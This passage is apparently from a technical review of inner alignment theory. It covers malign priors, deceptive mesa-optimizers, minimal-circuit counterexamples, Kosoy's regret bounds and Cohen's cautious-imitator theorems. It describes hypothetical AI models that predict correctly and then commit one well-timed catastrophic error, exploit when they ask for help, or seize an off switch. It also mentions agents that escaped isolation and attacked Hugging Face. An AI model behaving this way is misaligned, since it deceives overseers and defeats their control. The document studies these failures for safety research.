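*R* is within 0.02 of *U* on A and B, so it looks excellent to developers who have examined only those two policies. But C has the highest value under *R*, so a training method with δ = 0 is certain to return C, the one worthless policy. The theorem about training remains true, but ε is now 0.95, so the guaranteed lower bound on *U*(*t*) is only 0.9 − 1.9 = −1. A less exact method, with δ = 0.07, might have returned A.

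The derivation requires only that *R* overrate *t* by at most ε and underrate *b* by at most ε. But nobody knows before training which policy *t* will be, so developers have to limit the errors of *R* on every policy that training could return. Searching for high values of *R* also favours the policies that *R* overrates. The condition is still less strict than the unhackability that Skalse and colleagues studied, because it allows small reversals in the ranking.

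### Why the second step is hard to prove

In May 2021, Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* set out what stands in the way of a proof about training:

1. A rich space of models contains mesa-optimizers with harmful aims, even if they are a tiny fraction of it.
2. A powerful search returns models only from the very small part of the space that scores very well in training.
3. Some of the harmful mesa-optimizers score very well.
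4. The search may therefore return one of them.

A solution would prove that the chance of this is zero or very small. Demski thought many researchers were instead disputing the stories that make the problem plausible. One person he spoke to believed the danger applied to agents trained to pursue reward, but not to networks trained only to predict. Showing that the stories about reward are wrong for such networks doesn't prove that harmful models are absent from the search or that they score badly.

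He does not consider models that break out of their intended channels, for example by manipulating the hardware that trains them. The theorem above does not cover them either, so it would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had got around their isolation.

A proof also needs an exact definition of what it excludes. "A model that performs an internal search" is too vague, so Demski suggests choosing a working definition, preferably one that is *tight*. By this he means that it covers at least everything dangerous, and perhaps some harmless things as well, so that excluding what it covers excludes the danger. He offers four candidates:

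| What the proof would exclude | Is the definition tight? |
|---|---|
| Errors on new data | Yes, if the guarantee is strong enough |
| Errors on new data, weighted by importance | Intended to catch rare but important errors |
| A lot of computation during deployment | Unclear |
| An explicit representation of goals | Unclear |

The reason to limit computation is that a mesa-optimizer has to plan. But the CoinRun agent may act out of habit, in which case a limit on planning would not rule out its failure. The last candidate rests on the idea that a network can pursue an unintended goal competently in new situations only if it represents that goal compactly, rather than storing what to do in each familiar situation.

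In the same discussion, the researcher Adam Shimi proposed replacing "mesa-optimizer" with "learned goal-directed system". Demski replied that such definitions refer to an environment, and that people's model of the environment will always be imperfect. A system could then look harmless in the model but behave differently in the real world.

### One well-timed error

If we treat the problem as ordinary error on new data, we can use machine learning's existing theory of such error. However, most of that theory's guarantees concern averages. Suppose a theorem limits a system to one error in a million decisions, and one of the million is critical, such as whether to disconnect a power grid. If the error occurs at random, the chance that it affects the critical decision is one in a million. If the system contains an agent that chooses when to err, it can get the critical decision wrong every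 time and still satisfy the guarantee.

Weighting the decisions would help. If the critical decision counts as much as all the others together, getting it wrong produces a weighted error rate of about one half, which a limit of 1% would exclude. But someone has to know in advance which decisions are critical, which depends on the intended goal. A theorem about the value under *R* also avoids part of the problem, because an action that destroys all later reward would reduce that value by far more than δ, but this works only if the damage lowers the reward under *R*.

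Bayesian prediction has the same gap. The loss at each step is log₂(1/*q*) bits, where *q* is the probability the learner gave to what actually happened. If the true hypothesis predicts with certainty and starts with weight *w*, the learner's total loss is at most log₂(1/*w*). This guarantee is very strong because the bound doesn't grow with the number of predictions.

Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.4 and a *malign hypothesis*, one that predicts well in training but later yields catastrophic output, has a weight of 0.6. For a million steps, both predict every observation correctly, so their weights don't change. At the next step, the malign hypothesis makes a false prediction, and the learner gives that prediction a probability of 60%. The loss is log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32 bits, which is exactly what the guarantee allows. Bayes' rule then eliminates the malign hypothesis and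 the learner never errs again, but it has already made the catastrophic error.

People disagree about how reassuring such bounds are. In the discussion of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), one participant suggested paying $400 for an explanation of why the bounds exclude mesa-optimizers. Another pointed to the limit on total error. The first replied that a mesa-optimizer's average error could be well within that limit, and that it could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction.

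### Excluding malign hypotheses by their length

A natural remedy is to prefer simple models. Besides predicting the world, a malign hypothesis has to represent a goal, make plans and recognise the right moment to act, so it should probably need a longer description. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's prior weight, twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely.

Demski says nobody knows how to prove that there is such a gap, and gives several reasons to doubt that one exists. A model that predicts what people write must already describe goals and plans, because people have them, so a malign hypothesis could reuse that description with little added complexity. A short piece of added code might also turn any hypothesis into a malign one. And even with a good preference for simplicity, we can expect only that the true hypothesis is among the shortest, not that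 it is the shortest.

The number of malign variants matters too. If each is ten bits longer than the harmless hypothesis but there are 1,024 of them, together they have the same weight as the harmless one.

The most developed argument against relying on simplicity concerns the *universal prior*, proposed by Ray Solomonoff. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of *n* bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, however long the program takes to run. Paul Christiano argued that this prior is malign. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

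1. Some short programs simulate entire universes.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings develop.
3. The beings work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions, and that the program simulating the beings counts as one of the hypotheses.
4. They arrange for the part of their universe that the program outputs to match what those people have observed so far, so the program gains weight.
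5. At an important moment, they output a prediction that serves their own aims.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this would matter. People ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and act on the prediction immediately. If simulated beings control the prediction, they control what people take to be the result of that year's thought.

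Based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows a few simple rules, Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe with intelligent beings. Specifying a particular important decision that relies on the universal prior would take about a million bytes, so the description of the simulated universe is short by comparison. Xu makes clear that these figures are guesses.

Xu argues that the program contains the laws and starting state of a universe, and that the beings in it reason their way to the strategy of predicting correctly and then deceiving, so the program needs no instruction to deceive. If Xu is right, malign behaviour may add nothing to the program's length, even though "predict correctly, then deceive" seems to take more code than "predict correctly".

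The argument has weak points. Simulating other universes takes a lot of computing power, which the beings may have better uses for. Groups with opposing aims might cancel out one another's influence, although Xu thinks that one simple universe could dominate. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so no beings inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does. One reply in that discussion is that the beings need only an algorithm more efficient than the one they want to influence, and that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

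Wyeth, who used to reject the argument, now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. The universal prior treats the predictor as outside the world, so it may give too much weight to strange explanations of why the predictor's observations come from a robot's sensors rather than from, say, the inside of a star. But the simulated universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have a lot of computing power and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior isn't essential to the argument, so replacing it might not remove the problem.

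A proof has to rule out even unlikely possibilities, so anyone who wants to derive safety from simplicity has to show that the five steps fail, not just list reasons to doubt them.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. Changing the language changes lengths by at most a constant, which matters little in the long run to a learner that only predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of language can permanently affect an agent that acts. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step by doing nothing and would earn 1 per step by acting, but its prior gives a weight of 95% to a world in which acting leads to zero reward forever. It expects 0.05 per step from acting, so it does nothing and never gets the data that would correct its mistake.

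### Excluding them by the size of a circuit

Simulating a universe takes a vast amount of computation, so another remedy is to limit computation. One way is to choose the smallest circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that does a task well. A deceptive model needs extra gates to check whether training is over, and the hope is that the smallest circuit does not include them.

The smallest circuit is rarely a table of answers. A table for 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion rows, while an algorithm might need only a few thousand gates. Demski therefore expects small circuits to contain sophisticated algorithms wherever these exist. He also cites counterexamples by Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theoretical guarantees for AI.

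Hubinger's counterexample, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), is conditional:

1. Suppose there is a family of tasks for which the smallest successful circuit works by learning, so that it searches for a policy for the task at hand and then runs it.
2. Suppose that for one task in the family, this search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine the family into one large task, which starts by drawing one of the original tasks at random.
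4. A circuit does well on the large task exactly when it does well on average across the family. The smallest circuit is therefore the same one, and it behaves deceptively on one of the possible draws.

Choosing the smallest circuit limits the size of the whole circuit, but it does not make the search inside it favor small policies. The quickest way to find a policy may well be to look for a simple one, which brings back the problems of the previous remedy.

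A commenter noticed that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any property. The proof shows that the question about one task is equivalent to the question about a family of tasks, so the argument depends on whether the first two assumptions are true. A reviewer doubted the first, asking why a circuit meant to save gates would learn a policy instead of having it built in. Hubinger answered that with enough tasks, built-in policies take up more room. If a learning procedure needs a million gates and each stored policy needs a thousand, learning is smaller once there are more than a thousand tasks. The reviewer still expected good shortcuts to beat a general search. The counterexample therefore shows that "smallest" doesn't imply "safe" without some further assumption about the tasks, but it doesn't prove that small circuits are dangerous.

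The other counterexample doesn't require learning inside the circuit. Developers train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves, and use its predictions to win. The opponent knows that later games will be different, so in training it deliberately plays moves that teach the developers a reply it can exploit later. To predict these moves, the circuit has to reproduce the opponent's reasoning. The developers win in training and lose afterwards. As with Dr Nefarious, the hostile agent comes from the data, and choosing a smaller circuit doesn't remove it.

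### Combining length and run time

A third option is to penalise both. *Levin complexity* adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its run time, so that doubling the run time costs the same as one extra bit. Demski considers a general version,

> complexity = length + *f*(run time),

in which *f* sets how heavily time counts. Suppose a program has to produce a 100-bit answer. Storing the answer costs about 100 bits, so computing it is worthwhile only if *f*(run time) is below 100. If *f* is the logarithm to base 2, this permits up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps. If *f* is the square root, it permits only 10,000. Developers could thus set the limit below the amount of computation that they consider dangerous.

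But human intelligence would stay within such a limit. A person does about the same amount of processing for each new sentence, so the total grows only in proportion to the length of the output, and any program needs at least that much time to produce a long output. A slow computation can also be spread across many outputs. If a harmful action depends on cracking a password, which takes 10¹² steps, a traffic-control system that will produce a billion outputs can do 1,000 of those steps with each one. Shimi also worried that a limit strict enough to exclude mesa-optimizers might leave a system too weak to compete with others.

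Some researchers argue that a time penalty makes things worse, because a system short of time benefits from having goals that guide what it thinks about. Demski thought there was too little evidence to decide.

### Formal tools and the priors used in practice

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned whether formal tools suit the problem. In the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he argued that nobody would use them to write a constitution or understand human psychology, and asked why we should expect them to explain what large neural networks learn. He thought that when people know very little about something, they should first try to understand it qualitatively. He also thought that "we cannot rule it out" was not a sufficient reason to prioritize a possibility without a positive case that it would happen.

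Demski accepted much of this. He agreed that there had to be some positive case, and said he was most worried by the broadest one, which is that the models training searches include mesa-optimizers, and these would score well. He was still optimistic that some formal problems were worth working on, because he thought several directions were barely explored. Ngo's objection is a good reason not to put all effort into theorems, but it doesn't provide another way to get a guarantee.

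Hubinger disagreed about which prior to study. He wrote that even if the universal prior were harmless, the implicit prior of neural networks might not be, and he wasn't sure the two had much to do with each other. His main point was that whatever prior people use in practice will probably be malign, so finding a training process for which the arguments for malignity fail would be real progress, even without a proof. Demski replied that if the universal prior were safe and neural networks were not, he would argue for approximating the universal prior directly, though he admitted that abandoning neural networks would be giving up a lot.

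Hubinger's question is closer to the systems companies build but harder to treat mathematically. *How likely are malign priors over objectives* agrees that researchers understand little about how training selects between models that behave identically. The UK's AI Security Institute still treats this as a subject for research, and its *Learning Theory* agenda seeks to explain how a model can do well on its training loss yet act unsafely in a different setting.

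### Has curated training data solved the problem?

A much more optimistic claim, made in 2025, is that training on curated data has essentially solved inner alignment. The argument is that reinforcement learning is adversarial, because the learner finds whatever the rater overrates, while supervised training only teaches a model to reproduce a dataset. Developers can therefore include many labelled examples of both aligned and unaligned behaviour, and later ask the model only for the aligned kind. In experiments, including these examples from the start of training worked better than adding them at the end.

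On this view, if 99% of the examples are good, about 99% of the model's behaviour in similar situations should be good, and combining several runs can improve on that. If five runs are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. But runs of the same model are likely to share its faults, and if all five fail on the same questions, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

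Critics replied that developers will probably need reinforcement learning to create abilities that no dataset demonstrates, such as founding a company on an entirely new idea. They also pointed out that supervised training can go wrong in similar ways. A model that learns from examples people like may learn to flatter them, and an agent that keeps learning after training may come to interpret its original values differently.

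Those who argue for curated data accept that a model may pursue a different aim in new situations. They treat this as a general limitation of machine learning, but it is the inner alignment problem in the broad sense. Better data may well make failures rarer, but a success rate such as 99% is an average and does not rule out a single well-timed error.

### Kosoy's programme

In the discussion of Demski's post, Kosoy observed that many researchers are already proving weak guarantees for the neural networks people use, and gradually strengthening them. She wants instead to start by proving strong guarantees for algorithms that are far too slow to run, and then make those algorithms more practical. She hopes the two efforts will eventually meet.

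Her plan needs a good prior and a learner that asks for human feedback when its plausible hypotheses disagree, which should keep malign hypotheses from controlling the output. Making the learner more cautious also makes it less capable, so developers would have to choose a balance. Models that break out of their intended channels need a separate solution, which she did not yet have. The resulting system would only help design a better one, and would not drive cars or do other work where stopping to ask is dangerous. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) also describes a hypothesised method for learning a user's values. A later note on the agenda reports that it has more well-defined open problems than people to work on them.

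The guarantees she seeks are mostly *regret bounds*. Regret is the difference between the reward a learner collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. If total regret after *n* rounds is at most 10√*n*, the average regret per round is at most 10/√*n*, or 0.01 after a million rounds. This average corresponds to δ in the theorem about training.

Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* to avoid assuming that some hypothesis describes the world completely. In this framework, a hypothesis can give a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, it might specify only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 70%. Such a hypothesis can be true even though it leaves much of the world undescribed. The learner judges each decision by its worst expected result across the set. A bet that costs 0.5 and pays 1 if it rains has an expected profit between −0.1 and 0.2,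 so the learner declines it if it can do so at no cost.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, proved regret bounds for a general class of problems of this kind. They improved on the best known bounds in two special cases but did not address how much computation the method needs. According to *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the new bounds are not quite as tight as those for ordinary hypotheses.

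Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, on the programme of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, studies a learner that may name several possible outcomes. The learner errs if it misses the actual outcome or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. Apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of errors in *N* rounds is always constant, proportional to √*N*, or proportional to *N*. In the last case, the learner may keep making errors at the same rate forever.

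Steven Byrnes, a researcher who supports Kosoy's work, doubts that regret bounds can do as much as she hopes. If an AI system would score poorly for seizing its own off switch, a proof that it scores well would imply that it leaves the switch alone. But in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes argues that researchers would have to rule out such strange failures directly before they had any chance of proving the bound. A regret bound may therefore summarise a safety argument without making that argument easier to find.

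One special case that Appel and Kosoy treat also shows how far these theorems are from the one developers would want. In this case, a *bandit problem*, a learner chooses repeatedly among options and every round starts afresh. A mistake loses at most one round's reward, whereas a catastrophic action by a deployed system could prevent any later rounds.

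## A proved guarantee for an imitation learner

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) also proves a guarantee for a learner whose objective is to act as a particular person would, in a task that never restarts. It calls the person the *demonstrator* and the learner the *imitator*. Earlier theory covered only tasks that restart, such as driving when the learner gets a new car after every crash. Selling by email is a task that doesn't restart, because a salesperson who offends a client can't begin the relationship again.

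*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented this work as a way to limit what mesa-optimizers could accomplish, but acknowledged that eliminating them in practice might not be easy. The base objective is to match the demonstrator, so assuming outer alignment means assuming that a system that behaves like the demonstrator is good enough. The remaining task is to prove that the learner will not end up following a malign hypothesis that has imitated the demonstrator well so far.

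### How the imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite. Each model gives a probability for every action after every possible history, and each has a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight.
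2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these leading models gives it.
4. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.1. The second model stays because 0.3 is more than a tenth of 0.9, but the third is dropped because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98. If the two leading models give the actions "reply" and "wait" probabilities of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the imitator replies with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. With a smaller α, the imitator is more cautious because it keeps more models, up to 1/α.

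The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner averages its models. If a malign model assigns probability 1 to a catastrophic action and the true model assigns probability 1 to the right one, the lowest probability for every action is zero, so the imitator asks the demonstrator, whose answer eliminates the malign model. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, no malign model can make the imitator do something the demonstrator would never do.

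### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with an employee who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, the employee decides on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of ⅓, ⅔ or 1. The employee knows these probabilities by intuition but couldn't write them down. There are twelve probabilities with three possible values each, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models.

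A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a restaurant with a star quits after a single recommendation without one.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the researchers ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. The employee had to choose 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients made requests in three-eighths of the steps on average, so the imitator handled about 96% of the requests alone. The experiment shows that the method can save a lot of work, but the researchers had deliberately included the employee's true policy among the half-million models.

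### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability, which here means that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the imitator's models. Let *p* be the prior weight of that model, *k* the number of possible actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step *t*. Let *G* be the event that the true model is among the leading models at every step. The quantity

> *S* = *k*(24/*p* + 12)/α³

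appears in four of the results:

1. *Limited querying.* The expected value of θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … is at most *S*.
2. *The leading models contain the truth.* The probability of *G* is at least 1 − α/*p*.
3. *Convergence.* Let *d*ₜ be the total difference, over all actions, between the demonstrator's probabilities and those with which the imitator acts alone. If α < *p* and *G* occurs, the expected value of *d*₀³ + *d*₁³ + *d*₂³ + … is at most *S*/(1 − α/*p*).
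4. *Similar events.* If α < *p* and *G* occurs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what happens in *t* steps under the imitator and under the demonstrator is at most *S*^(1/3) *t*^(2/3)/(1 − α/*p*)² − ln(1 − α/*p*).
5. *Unlikely events stay unlikely.* If the demonstrator would cause an event *B* within *t* steps with probability *q*, then under the imitator

> Pr(*B* and *G*) ≤ *t*²*S* / (3 ln *x* − 3 ln ln(1 + *x*))³, where *x*³ = *t*²*S*/(27*q*).

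The last two theorems also require a condition called fairness, meaning that the environment and the demonstrator react to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The first three results are useful only in combination, because an imitator could satisfy the first by never asking and could match the demonstrator perfectly by always asking. The first theorem holds because the imitator asks only when its leading models disagree, and each answer is evidence about which of them is wrong. The theorem still allows the imitator to keep asking forever. If the probability of asking at step *t* were 1/√*t*, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would continue to ask after that.

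The second theorem has a short proof. When the data come from the true model, the reciprocal of that model's weight does not rise on average. The reciprocal starts at 1/*p*, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/*p*. The true model can leave the leading group only if its weight falls below α, which happens exactly when the reciprocal exceeds 1/α.

The fifth theorem comes closest to a safety guarantee, since *B* can be any disaster. Its bound goes to zero as *q* does, but very slowly. With two actions, *p* = 0.5 and α = 0.05, *S* is 960,000. For a run of 100 steps, the bound then falls to 1% only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the disaster is about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁶. A cruder argument gives a much better bound here. While *G* holds, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be, and when the imitator doesn't act, the demonstrator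 chooses. Each step therefore at most doubles the probability of a sequence of events, so Pr(*B* and *G*) is at most 2ᵗ*q* after *t* steps. If *q* is 10⁻³³, this is about 0.1% after 100 steps. With these numbers, the published bound becomes better only after a few million steps.

Neither bound applies when *G* fails, which can happen with probability up to α/*p*, or 10% in this example. Designers can lower this limit by choosing a smaller α, but *S* grows with the cube of 1/α. For the travel agency, if all the models start with equal weight, α/*p* is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but *S* is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That experiment had only 32,768 steps, so the sum of cubes in the first theorem could not have exceeded 32,768. The algorithm evidently works far better than the theorems can establish, at least in easy cases.

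Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses. Choosing α requires an estimate of *p*, which nobody can observe, and the realizability assumption is unrealistic in many settings because a computer model will never match a person exactly. They expect a close approximation might be enough but have not proved it.

### How many questions the imitator has to ask

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano gave an example in which the number of questions has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses and 1,000 potentially catastrophic decisions. On each decision, one hypothesis gives a different answer from the rest. In 999 cases, that hypothesis is a bad one and the rest are right. In the remaining case, it is the true hypothesis, and all the others give the same catastrophic answer. The learner has no way to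 identify that case, so it has to ask about every decision.

Christiano thought the true model of a person probably had a prior weight *p* below 2^(−10¹⁴). A learner that needed 1/*p* questions would then never finish. Cohen replied that the early data would eliminate hypotheses much faster than in the example, because most of them would fail to predict even one paragraph of the person's writing. If each answer eliminates half the remaining weight, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. This phase ends when all the surviving hypotheses can imitate the person and some of them err on purpose. From then on, the important quantity is the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one.

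Vanessa Kosoy turned this into a sketch of an algorithm for a demonstrator who never acts at random and has two actions, 0 and 1. It assumes that the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most *m* and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least *p*. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below *p*. At each step, it totals the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than *m*, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree, the learner takes the action with the larger total. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator which action to take.

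With *m* = 0.1 and totals of 0.5 for action 0 and 0.3 for action 1, the learner chooses 0, because 0 would still be ahead without the malign hypotheses. With totals of 0.45 and 0.4, it asks. At first, each answer removes about half the surviving weight, so it takes roughly log₂(1/*m*) questions to bring the total down to about *m*. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of *p* or more, and there are at most about *m*/*p* of these. The total is therefore roughly

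> log(1/*m*) + *m*/*p* questions.

If *m* is 2⁻²⁰ and *p* is 2⁻²³, this is about 20 + 8 = 28 questions. If *p* is 2⁻⁴⁰, it is about a million.

Christiano agreed that this resolved the problem for demonstrators who never act at random. For others, he expected the second term to be (*m*/*p*)², because a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error. He worried more that *m*/*p* might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Asking 2¹⁰⁰ questions at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, a malign model with a description only 100 bits shorter is enough to produce this ratio.

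Cohen guessed that malign models would instead be longer, because the part of such a model that predicts what the person would do should be simpler than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need a special algorithm, because choosing the simplest model would be enough. This reply is strong because the number of questions depends on the same unproved comparison of lengths that prevents a proof from simplicity alone. However, the algorithm that asks questions can still work if the true model is slightly longer than a malign one, while choosing the simplest model cannot.

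### When asking is itself dangerous

Abram Demski calls the general method the *consensus algorithm*. A learner keeps an ensemble of hypotheses, perhaps the 100 most probable, and acts only if they agree. If at least one of them is harmless and always correct, the malign ones can either go along with it or block the output. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski raises five objections:

1. Running 100 hypotheses takes about 100 times as much computation as running one. If only one training run in 10,000 produces a safe system, the ensemble needs around 10,000 members.
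2. Different training runs of the same method probably succeed or fail together, so adding more of them may not help.
3. The true hypothesis has to be in the ensemble and stay there, even when competitors make lucky guesses. An exact copy of one person's brain might be only one of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, by an estimate he considers conservative.
4. Malign hypotheses can control when the system asks for help.
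5. Nobody can compute in advance how long the system will take to settle on the right hypothesis, so it may need help at any time in the future.

The second theorem partly answers the third objection, because it allows for lucky competitors. But it requires α to be below *p*, so the imitator may have to run as many as 1/α models. If *p* is anywhere near Christiano's estimate, no computer could run that many.

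Demski considered the fourth objection the deal-breaker. His example, which he calls silly, is a self-driving car that asks for guidance just as it has to swerve to avoid a crash. A malign hypothesis could also trigger a request for guidance when the person on duty is tired, or when the request itself would set off a harmful chain of events. The hypothesis would lose weight afterwards, but a single request might be enough to do the harm.

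The theorems do not rule this out, because they assume that asking is harmless. In the mathematical setting, the demonstrator's choice takes effect at the same step, without delay, and fairness means that the environment doesn't react to the question. Kosoy's sketch makes a similar assumption, which she said people should question. Christiano also mentioned that many such systems might all stop and wait at the same moment. These problems matter less for a system that drafts documents, where a delay is a nuisance, than for one that drives a car or manages a power grid. The fifth objection makes them harder to avoid, because developers can't keep the system in a safe setting until it has finished asking.

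Another dispute was whether the result was about inner alignment at all. Evan Hubinger objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the learner a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayes' rule corresponds to the training process. It selects among models, some of which may be mesa-optimizers, and the algorithm limits what they can do. Hubinger still thought that most of the danger came from how gradient descent differs from Bayes' rule. Gradient descent usually returns one network, so there are no other models to compare its predictions with. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that large networks trained the same way tend to behave alike, which was also Demski's second objection.

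### Whether an imitator can exceed its demonstrator

A faithful imitator cannot do much that its demonstrator couldn't. The fifth theorem applies to any event, so it limits unlikely successes as well as unlikely disasters. If a mathematician has almost no chance of proving some theorem this year, a perfect imitation working at the same speed has almost no chance either. An imitator can still be faster and cheaper, and a company could run thousands of copies. Christiano was interested in using such copies in a scheme where many simulated people work on parts of a question, though he doubted the scheme would be aligned. Small extra risks add up across copies, so each imitation would have to be more accurate.

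To get better decisions than people make, developers usually train an imitator further by reinforcement learning and penalise the new policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, called the base policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence can be infinite between two policies that differ only slightly. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button but the imitator, being unsure, gives pressing it a probability of 1%. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

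The main theorem concerns situations that are new to the imitator. For any model of the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens, and then predicts that the demonstrator will nearly maximise the reward. Both fit the existing data equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and a Bayesian imitator's predictions still include it at that weight. After such an event, an agent can therefore switch to near-maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by about 20 bits in total, however long it continues. More human data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events become rarer extremely slowly.

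The researchers tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Each conversation had a fixed limit on total divergence from the original model. With a limit of 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, after which staying silent added little. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in 88.7% of comparisons. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, and the original model's conversations were judged better in 84.7% of comparisons.

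This supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It doesn't show that maximising reward is simple, which the theorem's more alarming uses require. The observed behaviour, a teacher staying silent, is also not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems they tested were too weak to produce the full failure.

They instead measure divergence from the cautious imitator of 2022. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy whose divergence from the imitator is within a given limit is therefore within the same limit of the demonstrator. With a limit of 10 bits, an agent could always do what the demonstrator would do only once in 1,024 attempts, which may be much better than the demonstrator's average. It could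 not do anything the demonstrator would never do. If the reward is wrong, though, the agent could choose the demonstrator's worst behaviour in 1,024 attempts.

The paper describes the likely result as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The agent still has to stop and ask when no policy is close enough to the cautious imitator. Nobody knows how to approximate that imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

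*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could receive a large negative reward, −*L*. Suppose it now earns 0.9 and expects a new scheme to earn 1 if nothing goes wrong. If *L* is 1,000 and the agent gives the scheme a 0.1% chance of ending at −*L*, the scheme's expected reward is about zero, so the agent keeps its current strategy.

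### Whether ordinary imitators are already safe

If imitation training is safe without a special algorithm, developers may not need to solve these problems for imitators. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with such control would let humanity die out. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so it would be a very poor imitation.

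One weakness of this argument is that nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so the record doesn't show what people would do with it. Another is that the argument assumes the imitation stays good in new situations, whereas a malign model would imitate well only until the moment it mattered. Cohen and Hutter therefore also answer six arguments for how an imitator could go wrong. Five of them are:

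| Why an imitator might be dangerous | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Predicting well requires choosing what to think about, and the part that chooses may seize resources to predict better | That part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world |
| Simulated beings may supply correct predictions and later a harmful one | A hypothesis that leaves out the beings and draws from the same possible worlds is simpler |
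| "Achieve the goal optimally" is simpler than "achieve it as a person would" | People don't act optimally, and the model has to fit all the data |
| The imitator may continue a story in which an AI takes over | A human author could not write a plan that would work in reality |
| Imitating human planning requires a planner inside the model | Computing a plan does not carry it out |

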